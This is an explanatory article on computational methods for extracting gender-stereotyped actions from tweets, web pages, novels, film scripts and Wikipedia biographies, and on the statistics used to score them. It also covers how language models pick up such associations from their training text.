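# Extracting stereotyped gender actions from web text, and how language models learn social stereotypes

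## What a stereotyped action is and how text can reveal it

A gender stereotype is a widely shared expectation, accurate or not, about what women or men are like or do. Some stereotypes concern traits, such as gentleness, and others concern actions, such as mowing the lawn, which people tend to associate with men, or becoming a nurse, which they tend to associate with women. People's writing carries traces of these expectations. In 2011, Amaç Herdağdelen and Marco Baroni scored thousands of everyday actions as masculine or feminine by counting phrases in tweets and web pages, and their scores partly matched people's judgments. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from far more text and can pick up similar associations.

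In this research, an action is a verb phrase that names something a person can do, such as "become nurse". Researchers drop the article and the verb ending so that "became a nurse" and "becomes a nurse" count as the same phrase. A gender stereotype about this action is what people expect about who becomes a nurse, but someone who asks how "become nurse" relates to gender could also mean who actually becomes one, whom writers describe as becoming one, or who talks about becoming one.

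Employment records give indirect evidence of who becomes a nurse. WHO's *Nursing workforce grows, but inequities threaten global health goals* (2025) reports that the world had 29.8 million nurses in 2023, and The Week's *International Nurses Day* (2025), drawing on the same WHO report, puts women's share at 85%. That share includes people who entered the job decades ago, so the share among this year's recruits could be higher or lower.

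Counting the actions in a text measures how writers describe men and women. "She became a nurse" adds one to the count for women whether the sentence comes from an obituary or a novel. The events in fiction never happened, so descriptions of them are not records of real behaviour. *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016) compared the verbs that amateur writers gave to male and female characters in online stories. Compared with male characters, female characters had 10.3 times the odds of squealing and 6.7 times the odds of giggling. Male characters had 4.3 times the odds of roaring and 1.5 times the odds of killing. The researchers wondered whether writers who were free to invent anything would depart from convention. On the whole the writers did not, whatever their gender or the genre.

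The people who talk about an action may not be the people who do it or are expected to do it. For example, a father might tweet that his daughter has become a nurse. Herdağdelen and Baroni found that women on Twitter mentioned building snowmen more often than men did, although the people they surveyed rated it as masculine.

Birga (2015), in *Judicial Gender Stereotyping and Women’s Access to Justice*, a presentation from the UN human rights office, defines a stereotype as a generalized view of the attributes that members of a group have, or of the roles they perform or should perform. Birga uses "stereotyping" only for applying that view to an individual. For example, the belief that nurses are usually women is a stereotype, and someone who takes a man on a hospital ward for a doctor may well have applied it. The direct way to find out what people expect of a group is to ask them.

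An expectation can be a stereotype whether or not it is accurate. *Gender Stereotypes* (2018), a review of the psychological evidence, allows that wide agreement suggests "a kernel of truth", but adds that expectations also affect how men and women define themselves and how others treat them. The expectation about nurses is a stereotype even though it matches the employment figures, which it may have helped to produce.

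Birga's definition also combines descriptive stereotypes, which are beliefs about what women or men typically do, with prescriptive ones, which are beliefs about what they ought to do. Psychologists separate the two. *Unfit or disliked*, a review of research on discrimination against women at work, links each to a different harm. Descriptive stereotypes lead people to expect poor performance from a woman in a job they think of as male, while prescriptive ones lead them to penalize her for not behaving as they think a woman should. Counting how often "she" appears with "become nurse" cannot distinguish the two, because a writer who thinks most nurses are women and one who thinks nursing is proper work for a woman may produce the same sentence.

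### Meaning from neighbouring words

Every text method starts from a corpus, a large body of text that researchers collect for analysis or for training a program. The simplest pattern to look for in a corpus is co-occurrence, the appearance of two words or phrases near each other. Researchers often define "near" as within a fixed window, such as four words on either side. If "she" appears near "become nurse" more often than "he" does, after adjusting for how common each pronoun is, the action is more strongly associated with women in that corpus.

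Herdağdelen and Baroni worked with fairly direct counts. Many later studies rely on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words used in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with the word "ongchoi" in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. Suppose a reader who has never seen the word comes across ongchoi sautéed with garlic, ongchoi over rice, and ongchoi leaves with salty sauces. The reader has seen spinach and chard described in similar ways, and correctly guesses that ongchoi, also called water spinach, is a leafy green.

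A program can make the same guess by arithmetic. For each word, it records how often every other word falls inside the window, and the resulting list of counts, a vector, stands for the word. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia, cut down here to three neighbours:

| Word | near "pie" | near "data" | near "computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
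| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction. For words *v* and *w*, with counts $v_i$ and $w_i$, it is

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{\sum_i v_i w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the products. Dividing by the length of each list keeps a frequent word, which has large counts everywhere, from looking similar to almost any other word. With raw counts, the result ranges from 0 to 1. "Information" scores 0.996 with "digital" and 0.018 with "cherry".

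Lists of raw counts are unwieldy because each is as long as the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 entries, and most entries are zero. A word embedding is a shorter list, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, which a program adjusts until words from similar contexts have similar lists. The individual numbers no longer have a clear interpretation, but cosine similarity still works on them, though it can now fall as low as −1.

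Embeddings also let a word acquire a gender association indirectly. Suppose that in some corpus "she" rarely appears near "phlebotomist" but often appears near "nurse", and the two job titles are used in similar sentences. A direct count would show almost no association between "she" and "phlebotomist". In an embedding, "phlebotomist" will tend to be close to "nurse", and so closer to the female words as well.

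A language model, by contrast, takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. After "So long and thanks for", the example model in Jurafsky and Martin (2026), a later draft of the same textbook, gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's knowledge at this stage comes from practice at prediction, not from facts that people typed in. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, that practice covered more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

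Jurafsky and Martin list some of what a model could learn this way: that dahlias and peonies are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2, that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. The last item on their list is "The professor said that", followed by "he". A model that meets many such sentences might learn to associate professors only with male pronouns. In training, a correct guess at the pronoun counts as much as a correct guess at the square root. Boleda (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Distributional Semantics*, makes the stronger claim that models often amplify the social biases in their data as well as absorbing them.

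### Why anyone wanted a list of stereotypes

Herdağdelen and Baroni were working on an older problem in artificial intelligence, how to give computers common sense. Expert systems, programs that encode the knowledge of a human specialist, worked only within narrow fields and could fail absurdly outside them. Sherron (2000), in *Constructing Common Sense*, repeats an example from Douglas Lenat and R. V. Guha in which a program for diagnosing skin disease is given a description of a rusty old car and diagnoses measles. Lenat's answer was Cyc, a project to write down in formal terms the things people take for granted, so that other programs could use them. Open Mind Common Sense, which ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1999 to 2016, instead asked the public for such facts, and more than 15,000 contributors supplied over a million in English.

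Sherron, following the critic Alison Adam, thought that people probably have somewhat different stocks of common sense, whereas Lenat had written as though a professor, a waitress, a six-year-old and a lawyer all shared one. If Sherron was right, the people who fill the database choose whose common sense goes in, probably without noticing, and their choice then appears in the database as universal. A stereotype such as "nurses are women" could sit beside "water is wet" with nothing to mark the difference. Because Cyc was to draw its inferences in the background, users might see a conclusion without seeing the assumption behind it.

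Sherron was warning about what could happen, and did not produce a stereotyped entry from Cyc. Sherron also conceded that the argument might overstate the case, since Cyc was one more computer program. The reply to that concession was that Cyc's backers hoped for millions and eventually billions of copies, and at that scale a hidden assumption would reach nearly everyone who used a computer.

Sherron's proposed remedy kept the database. Cyc could already divide its knowledge into "microtheories", compartments that may contradict one another without breaking the system. Sherron wanted these to hold the common sense of different groups, each tagged with its developer, so that a user could trace a doubtful conclusion to whoever supplied the premise. Part of the appeal was that this would also serve Cyc's own purpose, since a program that checks a medical problem against several bodies of common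 sense has more chances of finding an answer that the mainstream view misses.

Herdağdelen and Baroni, who cite Sherron, tried to add a different kind of label to actions from Open Mind Common Sense, a number for how masculine or feminine people expect each action to be. Such a label turns a claim about women into a claim about people's beliefs. "Women become nurses" is a generalization that is false of most women, but "People expect women to become nurses more than they expect it of men" can be true however many men go into nursing. A program with only the first statement has a bad premise about the next applicant for a nursing job. The second could let a program interpret a surprised remark about a male nurse without concluding anything about the applicant, though whether a system ought to hold such knowledge at all is a separate dispute.

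The score still falls short of what Sherron asked for, because it does not show whose expectation it measures. It is pooled from a huge number of web pages, so there is no developer to tag, and it hides any differences between the expectations of old and young people, or of people in different countries.

### Gender as two categories

That figure also falls on a single scale, with men at one end and women at the other. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) covered 304 papers and found that most of them likewise treat gender as a binary variable, and that most of the work concerns English or other languages with plentiful data. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports the same finding from the same 304 papers, so it is not independent evidence and leaves out more recent research on chatbots.

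A method that compares "he" with "she" leaves out people who are neither men nor women, including those whose pronoun is "they". Counting "they" as well would not easily fix this, because the word usually refers to several people. *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023) recommends adding inclusive pronouns to corpora and testing models on them. It also criticizes the many studies that never explain how they determined people's gender. Herdağdelen and Baroni explain that they guessed it from Twitter users' first names. Because they used a list of male and female names, they could only label a user male, female or unknown, so a non-binary user called Jack would be labeled male.

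Placing actions on a single line also loses information about men and women. People may firmly expect both mothers and fathers to protect a child, and may have no gendered expectation about chewing food, yet both actions land near zero. Expectations also vary among women. Birga's definition of a stereotype extends to subgroups, such as lesbians and girls, and people expect different things of a ten-year-old girl than of her grandmother. Counting every "she" in a corpus the same way averages the two together.

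## Finding actions in text and deciding who performs them

A program that scores actions must first find them in text and then assign a gender to each one. Herdağdelen and Baroni (2011), in *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text*, did both with rules simple enough to apply by hand, and it is easy to see how the rules fail. Most later researchers have used parsers, programs that work out the grammar of a sentence, and a few have recently tried asking a language model.

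### The list of actions

Open Mind Common Sense held 267,364 distinct concepts at the time, most of them phrases such as "door knob" and "apple tree". The two researchers kept every phrase that began with a verb, which left 49,754 actions. They treated a word as a verb if a tagger, a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, had labeled it a verb far more often than anything else in a large collection of web pages.

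Volunteers typed these phrases while describing everyday life, so the list is full of ordinary actions like making money and coming home. It also includes messy entries that the researchers did not try to remove. For example, "do what" became an action because someone had entered the claim that a preserve is located at "do what".

To find the actions, the researchers reduced the words in their corpora to dictionary forms, so that "The schools were closed" became "the school be close". The program then looked for the words of each phrase in order, with at most one other word between them. "Become nurse" therefore matches "became a nurse", but the search misses "mowed the front lawn" because two words separate the verb and noun. It also matches some phrases that mean something else, such as "longing for holiday" for the concept "long holiday", an example the researchers give.

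Some of these errors reached the results. Two of the ten most masculine actions on Twitter were "unite state" and "operate system". The program almost certainly produced these from "United States" and "operating system" by reducing "united" and "operating" to verbs. Men in the sample may well have mentioned the country and the software more than women did, but neither phrase describes an action.

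### Two corpora and two rules

The Edinburgh Twitter Corpus contains 97 million tweets in many languages, posted between November 2009 and February 2010. Herdağdelen and Baroni kept the 34 million that looked English, with at most 20% non-English words. They guessed users' gender from lists of popular American first names and dropped everyone whose name was not listed, so the method favours people with common American names. About a third of the English tweets remained, 5.2 million by men and 5.9 million by women, with roughly a million users of each gender.

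On Twitter, an action counts as a man's action if a man tweets about it, whoever performs it. The reasoning was that people tweet about what matters to them, including what they do themselves. This had some support from a 2010 study, in which Naaman and colleagues sorted 3,379 personal tweets and found that more than 40% described what the poster was doing or feeling at that moment.

The researchers had no list of users' real genders, so they checked their guesses by counting who used phrases that mostly one gender would use. Of the users who wrote "my husband", 93% had women's names, as did 90% of those who wrote "my boyfriend". Of those who wrote "my wife", 87% had men's names, but only 73% of those who wrote "my girlfriend" did. That last figure probably understates how accurate the guesses were, since many women call a female friend "my girlfriend" and some have a romantic girlfriend.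 The check is indirect, but if names had been useless for guessing gender, all four figures would have been near 50%.

The other corpus, ukWaC, has 2 billion words from pages on the .uk domain, collected between 2005 and 2007. Web pages rarely come with an author's name that a program can use, so for this corpus the program took the gender from the sentence. For each action, it found the nearest pronoun or proper name to the left. It counted the action for men if that word was "he" or a man's name, and for women if it was "she" or a woman's name. "Jack tried to solve the problem" adds one to the male count for "solve problem", whoever wrote it.

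With these rules, 47% of the actions (23,455) received a gender score from ukWaC and 43% (21,442) from Twitter. After the researchers removed users of unknown gender, the Twitter text was only about a twelfth the size of ukWaC, so tweets seem to be a much denser source of everyday actions. But these percentages don't measure how often each action appeared, and a score based on three tweets is unreliable.

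### The same sentences under both rules

Suppose a man named Tom tweets each of these sentences, and each also appears on a British web page. The action is "mow lawn".

| Sentence | Who mows? | Twitter rule | ukWaC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| She mowed the lawn. | a woman | male | female |
| The lawn was mowed by Emma. | Emma | not found | not found |
| Emma said, "I mowed the lawn." | Emma | male | no count |
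| A gardener should check for stones before he mows the lawn. | anyone | male | male |
| Emma, who lives with Jack, mowed the lawn. | Emma | male | male |
| Emma has never mowed the lawn. | nobody | male | female |

The Twitter rule uses only Tom's name, so it gives the same answer whenever it finds the phrase. This works well for a tweet like "I mowed the lawn", where the author is the person mowing. Herdağdelen and Baroni found that among Twitter phrases with a pronoun attached, half used "I". In the other half, the pronoun referred to somebody else or to a group that included the author.

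Both searches miss the passive because "lawn" comes before "mow". In the quotation, the nearest pronoun to the left is "I", which is neither "he" nor "she", so on a strict reading the ukWaC rule skips the sentence. Skipping sentences lowers the counts, but it skews them towards one gender only if writers use passives or quotations more for one gender than the other.

Wrong counts do more damage, especially when most of them add to the same gender's total. The sentence about Emma and Jack is counted for men because Jack's name is nearer the verb. A sentence about Jack, who lives with Emma, would be wrongly counted for women, so over millions of sentences such mistakes mostly blur the difference between men and women. The gardener's "he" causes a worse error. Writers have long used "he" for people in general and have seldom used "she" that way, so this error nearly always adds to the male count.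 Herdağdelen and Baroni suspected it when they saw "do in", "do to" and "do what" among the ten most masculine actions in ukWaC.

Other entries in the ukWaC lists have simpler explanations. "Think himself" came out masculine and "think herself" feminine because the phrases themselves contain gendered pronouns. "Take place" was the second most feminine action, although it describes events rather than people. The rule accepts any name to the left of the verb, whether or not it belongs to the verb's subject, so it could count "The match in Victoria took place on Sunday" as something a woman did.

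### Using grammar to find the subject

A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on and labels the link. In "Emma, who lives with Jack, mowed the lawn", it links "Emma" to "mowed" as the subject and "lawn" to "mowed" as the object. It connects "Jack" to "lives", so a program won't pick him as the one who mowed, even though his name is closer to "mowed" than Emma's. In "The lawn was mowed by Emma", the parser labels "lawn" as the subject of a passive verb, and a program can then treat Emma as the one who mowed and the lawn as the object.

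Linguists call the one who performs an action the agent and the one who undergoes it the patient. Emma is the agent in both "Emma kissed Jack" and "Jack was kissed by Emma", but she is the grammatical subject only in the first. The 2011 rules could detect "kiss" near a woman's name but could not determine whether she was kissing or being kissed.

Parsing does not identify who "he" refers to in the gardener example, and a program has to check separately for "never". The quotation also needs coreference resolution, which means working out that "I" and "Emma" refer to the same person.

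*Shirtless and Dangerous* used close to the simplest version of the method. The researchers parsed 1.8 billion words from about 600,000 stories on Wattpad, an amateur writing site, and kept each verb whose subject was "he" or "she". This gave 42 million actions, 25 million by male characters and 17 million by female characters, and they adjusted for the difference. They also paid people to sort the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives into categories such as "violent" and "submissive".

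Many of the category differences were much smaller than those for single verbs like "squeal". Words in the "violent" category had only 1.10 times the odds of going with a male character, and "angry" words only 1.05. The average for "angry" words combines some that go more often with female characters, such as "stomp" and "huff", and others that go more often with male characters, such as "snarl" and "beat".

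The Wattpad study is also relevant to the choice between using the author's gender and the character's. The correlation between male and female authors' odds ratios was 0.98, so the author's gender hardly mattered. The researchers could predict it from the stereotypes in a story only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Applying the Twitter rule to Wattpad authors' gender would therefore have missed most of the pattern. Tweets are different because the author is so often the one performing the action.

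### Books, and the trouble with "kiss"

Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling*, used far more text: an existing collection of parsed phrases from 3.5 million digitized books (11 billion words). They looked for verbs attached to "he", "she" and a list of gendered nouns such as "king" and "queen" or "uncle" and "aunt". They found 41 million pairs in which the noun was the subject of the verb and 14 million in which it was the object. Their model estimates how much a male or female noun raises the probability of each verb above its usual level, and sorts the verbs into positive, negative and neutral.

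When men were the subject in the books, the verbs that stood out included "succeed", "win", "fight", "murder" and "kill". For women they included "smile", "dance", "giggle", "weep", "scold" and "gossip". When men were the object, the verbs included "praise", "thank", "defeat", "bribe" and "depose". For women they included "marry", "woo", "escort", "insult" and "rape".

The researchers then sorted the verbs into fifteen broad types and tested for gender differences. Verbs with women as subjects more often concerned the body than verbs with men as subjects. No type differed significantly when women or men were the objects. The researchers found fewer differences for verbs than for adjectives, which is consistent with the Wattpad finding that 72% of the words significantly tied to female characters were adjectives. Writers may mark gender more through how they describe people than through what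 they have them do. If so, a list of actions would show gender differences less clearly than a list of descriptions.

The object lists also contain "weep", "scream" and "exclaim", with women as the supposed objects, even though "exclaim" can't take a person as its object. A likely cause is that older novels often put the speaker after the verb, as in "exclaimed the lady", which a parser can easily mistake for a verb and its object. If so, some of the actions listed as done to women in the books were performed by them.

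Results for the verb "kiss" vary with the text and the method. On Wattpad, it was associated with male subjects, at 2.4 times the odds. In the 3.5 million books, it stood out for women both as subjects and as objects. In film scripts, it was more often done to male characters. A researcher with only one of these corpora might report that kissing is masculine, or feminine, without any sign that the result might not hold for other texts.

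### Who acts on whom

The film result comes from Martinez, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2022), in *Boys don't cry (or kiss or dance)*. They collected 1.2 million sentences of action description from 912 scripts for films made between 1909 and 2013. Parsers trained on news handle scripts badly because the language is clipped and odd, so the researchers paid people to mark the agent and patient of verbs in a sample. They kept 9,613 sentences that passed several rounds of checking and used most of them to train their own labeling program, built on an early language model called BERT.

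The program's F1 scores were 96.8 for actions, 89.8 for agents and 73.0 for patients. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and reaches 100 when both are perfect. Gender came from cast lists where possible, and otherwise from names, pronouns and words like "aunt". In a test on 400 characters, a label of "male" or "female" was right 91% of the time, but the program correctly labeled only 67% of the female characters and 63% of the male ones.

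Martinez and colleagues found 378 actions whose frequency depended on the agent's gender. Male characters were less likely to sob, cry, snuggle or giggle. Only 60 actions depended on the patient's gender, perhaps partly because the program was much worse at finding patients. Female characters were more often looked at, gawked at and kidnapped, and male characters were more often shot. Two men rarely kissed, hugged or danced with each other, and they kissed and hugged less often than two women did.

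They also conclude that male characters have more agency, since there were 479,136 male agents and only 227,196 female ones. Most of that gap is there because the scripts have about twice as many men as women. Among the characters labeled male or female, women were 32% of the agents and 34% of the patients, which is a real difference in a sample this size, but a small one.

Stuhler (2024), in *The gender agency gap in fiction writing (1850 to 2010)*, avoids this problem by looking at what men and women do to each other. Each of these actions involves one man and one woman, so a surplus of men in the book cannot directly skew the count. Stuhler parsed 87,531 works of fiction with rules that cover passives and phrases like "starts to kiss" and "talks to". BookNLP, a program built for English fiction, linked names and pronouns to characters. Stuhler then kept pairs of characters with at least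 five actions between them, which left 568,302 relationships between a man and a woman.

On average, the man performed 53.6% of the actions and the woman 46.4%. The gap nearly halved between 1850 and 2010, though it widened again for much of the twentieth century. Part of the gap arises because men are more often the main characters, and main characters do more. When Stuhler adjusted for how central each character is, the gap shrank by less than a fifth.

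Individual actions varied much more. Men did most of the wooing and proposing, while women did most of the refusing, accepting and clinging. Inspired by the word "mansplain", Stuhler also checked who explains things to whom. Men did 61.0% of the explaining in 18,518 cases, about seven percentage points above their share of all actions.

In Stuhler's study, the author's gender did matter. Both men and women had male characters act more often than female characters, but in some periods the gap was around three times as large in men's books as in women's. This need not contradict the Wattpad result, because the Wattpad researchers compared which verbs go with which gender, while Stuhler compared how often each gender acts on the other. Two novelists could use the same verbs for each gender but differ in how often they have men act on women.

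When a program gets some characters' genders wrong, it mixes men's actions with women's and makes the two groups look more alike. Stuhler estimates that the true gap may be about 0.8 percentage points wider than the measured one.

### Marriages under "Career"

Deciding whose gender to use is much easier in a biography, because the whole page is about one person. Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, collected Wikipedia pages for 10,412 celebrities in eight occupations and compared the sections headed "Career" and "Personal Life". Their program looked for words that signal an event, which are usually verbs but can also be nouns like "wedding" that a search for verbs and their subjects would miss.

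They assigned each event to the gender of the person the page is about. The five events most typical of women's career sections include marriage, a wedding or divorce for writers, actors, comedians, podcasters and dancers, but not for artists, chefs or musicians. None of the three appears in the men's career lists. The list for male writers includes "election" and "protest", and the list for male actors includes "arrest" and "war".

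The pages for the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers, who eloped to Arizona in 1930, show this pattern. Young's page described the elopement under "Career", while Withers's put it under "Personal Life". The two passages describe the same marriage in similar words, so the difference must come from where editors put it rather than from what the couple did. Both passages also mention *Too Young to Marry*, a film the couple made, and a program that counts event words could mistake the title for another marriage.

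Sun and Peng also tested whether their tool performed differently on text about men and women. They marked the events in 10,508 sentences by hand. The tool found 89.8% of the events in men's career descriptions and 87.1% in women's. They then took sentences where the tool had correctly found an event and swapped in 50 women's names and 50 men's names, changing the pronouns to match. If the tool found "divorce", for example, noticeably less often with women's names, they raised the women's count to compensate. The names made little difference for most events, so the tool is unlikely to have produced the pattern on Wikipedia.

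### Asking a language model to do the reading

In principle, a language model could handle every sentence about the lawn by connecting "I" with Emma, recognizing that the gardener might be anyone, and leaving out the mowing that never happened. Recent tests suggest that models do well at choosing between a few labels but less well at finding every action in a long text.

*SPAGBias* (2026) took on the easier task, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to read stories about men and women and label each character's role as leader, supporter, observer or dependent. Two linguists also labeled 100 of the stories, initially agreeing on 93 and settling the rest by discussion. GPT-4o matched their final answer in 95. Only eight of the 100 stories had a dependent character, so the test provides little evidence of how well GPT-4o labels that role, which matters in a study of gender. *LLM_annotate* (2026), which presents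 a software package for this kind of labeling, cites a 2024 comparison by Jaipersaud and colleagues in which language models did better than specialized programs at judging characters' intelligence, appearance and power.

In *Computational Representations of Character Significance in Novels* (Mian, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), literary scholars on the team counted each character's actions in every chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* and *Jane Eyre*, separately from speech and thought. The team then compared the scholars' counts with those from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and from a method built on BookNLP.

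How they asked made an enormous difference. These are the results for actions in *Pride and Prejudice*, where the error is the average difference from the scholars' count per character per chapter:

| Method | Average error | Correlation with the scholars' counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole chapter, everything at once | 1.98 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini, short passage, one character and one feature at a time | 12.69 | 0.67 |
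| GPT-4o-mini, marking the words that show each action | 1.52 | 0.74 |
| BookNLP method | 1.92 | 0.73 |

Asking narrow questions made the model count far too many actions. The scholars had found only about 30 actions per chapter across all characters, so an average error of nearly 13 per character made these counts useless. Asking the model to mark the words worked best, slightly better than BookNLP, but it still missed many of Elizabeth Bennet's actions. The language-model methods also often left out minor characters. Mian and colleagues chose BookNLP for the rest of their work and warned against using a language model as a quick labeling tool. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when it came out in 2024, so the best current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

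BookNLP did poorly on *Jane Eyre*, whose narrator calls herself "I". Across everything the researchers counted, its results had a correlation of 0.44 with the scholars' results, which rose to 0.86 after the researchers corrected the narrator's identity by hand. They left first-person novels out of the rest of the study. The quotation in the lawn sentences poses the same problem, but here it affects the whole book. The name on the cover can't solve it the way a user's name does on Twitter, because the author of *Jane Eyre* isn't its narrator.

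A language model can also do a single step of a larger method. In *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) studied the word "man" in novels and wanted to exclude cases where it means people in general. They had three language models label each use as generic or male, compared a sample of the labels with human judgments, and removed the generic uses. Removing generic uses of "he" in the same way would address the error that biased the ukWaC scores towards men.

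### What each method needs and misses

| Method | What it needs | What it misses or gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Author's gender (Twitter, 2011) | users' first names | who performs the action; users with unlisted names |
| Nearest name or pronoun (ukWaC, 2011) | a tagger and a list of names | passives, quotations, generic "he", sentences with two people |
| Subject and verb (Wattpad, books) | a parser | characters who appear only by name; the rest of the action |
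| Agent and patient (film, fiction) | a parser or trained labeler, and a way to link names with pronouns | many patients; characters whose gender is unclear |
| Event words in biographies (Wikipedia) | pages about one person of known gender | which person in the passage took part |
| Language model | careful instructions and a hand-labeled sample | some actions, and minor characters |

Which of these methods is best depends on the purpose. The author's gender is the right choice for studying what women talk about, and a parser would only hinder that work. For studying how writers portray women, the person in the sentence matters, and parsing is clearly better than taking the nearest name.

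The Wattpad and book studies were better at identifying who performed an action, but they recorded only single verbs, so "became a nurse" and "became king" were both counted as "become", and mowing the lawn was counted as "mow". Herdağdelen and Baroni recorded the whole action but were bad at identifying who performed it. A parser could capture both the action and the person by finding the subject of each phrase on the Open Mind list, though longer phrases are rarer than single verbs, so each count would rest on fewer sentences.

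## Scoring each action and checking the scores against people's judgments

The fewer sentences mention an action, the more easily its count can lean towards one gender by chance. If three men and no women tweet about an action, that is hardly evidence about men in general. The gender balance of the whole text also matters. Women wrote slightly more than half of the tweets Herdağdelen and Baroni used, so an action mentioned equally often by men and women leans slightly towards men. The researchers handled both problems with one formula, then had people rate a sample of the actions to see how well the scores matched the raters' expectations.

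### The 2011 score

Let $m$ be the number of times men mention an action, $f$ the number of times women mention it, and $n$ the total. (In ukWaC, $m$ and $f$ count mentions of men and women doing the action.) Across all actions, men account for a share $p$ of the mentions. If gender made no difference to this action, each mention would come from a man with probability $p$, and $m$ would behave like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a slightly unfair coin.

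The binomial distribution describes such tosses. The expected number of heads is $np$, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically strays from that number, is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The score is the surplus of male mentions, measured in standard deviations:

$$s=\frac{m-np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}$$

A positive score means that the action leans towards men and a negative score that it leans towards women.

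The numerator of the formula in Herdağdelen and Baroni's paper is printed as $m-p$. This must be a misprint for $m-np$, because they describe subtracting the expected value of a binomial distribution, which is $np$. With $m-p$, every action that a man had mentioned even once would be scored as masculine, and their lists of feminine actions would make no sense.

Here are two actions with invented counts, taking $p$ as 0.47, which is close to men's share of the tweets:

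| | "tune guitar" | "eat lunch" |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions by men | 60 | 4,900 |
| All mentions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expected mentions by men | 47 | 4,700 |
| Standard deviation | 4.99 | 49.9 |
| Score | 2.6 | 4.0 |

"Eat lunch" gets a higher score than "tune guitar", although men account for only 49% of its mentions, compared with 60% for "tune guitar". A surplus of two percentage points is very unlikely to be luck when an action has 10,000 mentions, but even a surplus of 13 points could be luck when it has 100. For any given surplus, the score grows with the square root of the number of mentions, so an action mentioned 100 times as often scores ten times as high.

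The score therefore measures how confident someone can be that a lean exists, and it somewhat overstates that confidence. The coin-toss model treats every mention as independent, but a man who tweets about his guitar every evening adds a mention each time. Also, 21,442 actions had a Twitter score. If none of them had a real lean, roughly 200 would still score above 2.6 or below −2.6 by chance.

### Measuring the size of the lean

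The log odds ratio measures how strongly an action leans, however often people mention it. The odds that a mention of "tune guitar" comes from a man are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds for all actions together are 0.47 to 0.53, or about 0.89. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.69, and the natural logarithm of 1.69 is 0.53. The same calculation for "eat lunch" gives 0.08. With $M$ and $F$ as the total mentions by men and women across all actions, the formula is

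$$L=\log\frac{m/f}{M/F}$$

A statistician would usually leave the action's own mentions out of $M$ and $F$, but few actions are common enough for this to matter. The Wattpad figures were also odds ratios, but without the logarithm, so the 2.4 times higher odds of kissing for male characters would be a log odds ratio of about 0.88.

Other researchers reach the same number through pointwise mutual information, or PMI, the logarithm of how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. With $N=M+F$, chance predicts that men will mention the action $nM/N$ times. The PMI values for men and women are

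$$\text{PMI}(\text{action},\text{men})=\log\frac{mN}{nM},\qquad \text{PMI}(\text{action},\text{women})=\log\frac{fN}{nF}$$

Subtracting the second from the first cancels $n$ and $N$ and leaves $\log\frac{mF}{fM}$, which is $L$. For "tune guitar", men's mentions are 1.28 times the number expected by chance, and women's are 0.75 times. The logarithms are 0.244 and −0.281, and the difference is again 0.53. Studies that subtract PMI values and studies that report log odds ratios therefore use the same measure, at least when they count the same things.

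Log odds work poorly for rare actions. For the action that three men and no women mention, $f$ is zero and the log odds ratio is infinite. Adding a half to each count is a common fix, but it still gives 2.07, about four times the figure for "tune guitar". Ranking thousands of actions by log odds tends to fill the top of the list with phrases that almost nobody used. The binomial score for the action mentioned by three men is an unremarkable 1.8.

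When the lean is modest, the two measures have a simple relationship:

$$s\approx L\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

The two scores can differ widely on real data, as they do for Stuhler's count of who explains things to whom in fiction. Measured against men's share of all actions, the 18,518 cases give a binomial score of about 19 but a log odds ratio of only 0.29. The lean is almost certainly real, but it is weaker than the lean in the invented "tune guitar" example, which scored 2.6.

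The binomial score is better for deciding whether an action leans toward one gender, while log odds are better for comparing how gendered two actions are, if both are mentioned often. A researcher can combine them by dropping the actions with weak binomial scores and ranking the rest by log odds. Among common actions, log odds might match human ratings better, because someone who rates "mow lawn" as masculine is presumably not thinking about how often people tweet about it. Herdağdelen and Baroni reported results only for the binomial score.

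### Reading the top-ten lists

These are the highest-scoring actions in each direction:

| Masculine, Twitter | Masculine, ukWaC | Feminine, Twitter | Feminine, ukWaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| make money | do so | go bed | give birth |
| get free | take over | feel like | take place |
| want make money | think himself | want go | find out |
| make playoff | do in | feel good | become pregnant |
| unite state | do to | make smile | let know |
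| earn money | keep himself | make cry | see herself |
| operate system | do what | go school | take part |
| go down | become king | go sleep | provide information |
| try out | go close | come home | think herself |
| come soon | raise up | see new | add basket |

Three of the ten masculine actions on Twitter concern money and one concerns sport, while several of the feminine ones concern feelings, which fits familiar stereotypes. But the top feminine action on Twitter is going to bed, which few people would call feminine. This is probably because "go bed", like "eat lunch", is so common that a slight lean toward one gender produces a very large score. The paper doesn't print the counts, so this is a guess, but nearly all the actions in the Twitter columns are phrases that people use constantly.

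"Give birth", "become pregnant" and "become king" would probably score as strongly gendered on any measure. Stereotypes aren't needed to explain them, since kings are men by definition and nearly everyone who gives birth is a woman. "Add basket" probably comes from the "add to basket" buttons on shopping sites, where the nearest name to the left could be a woman's name in a product description.

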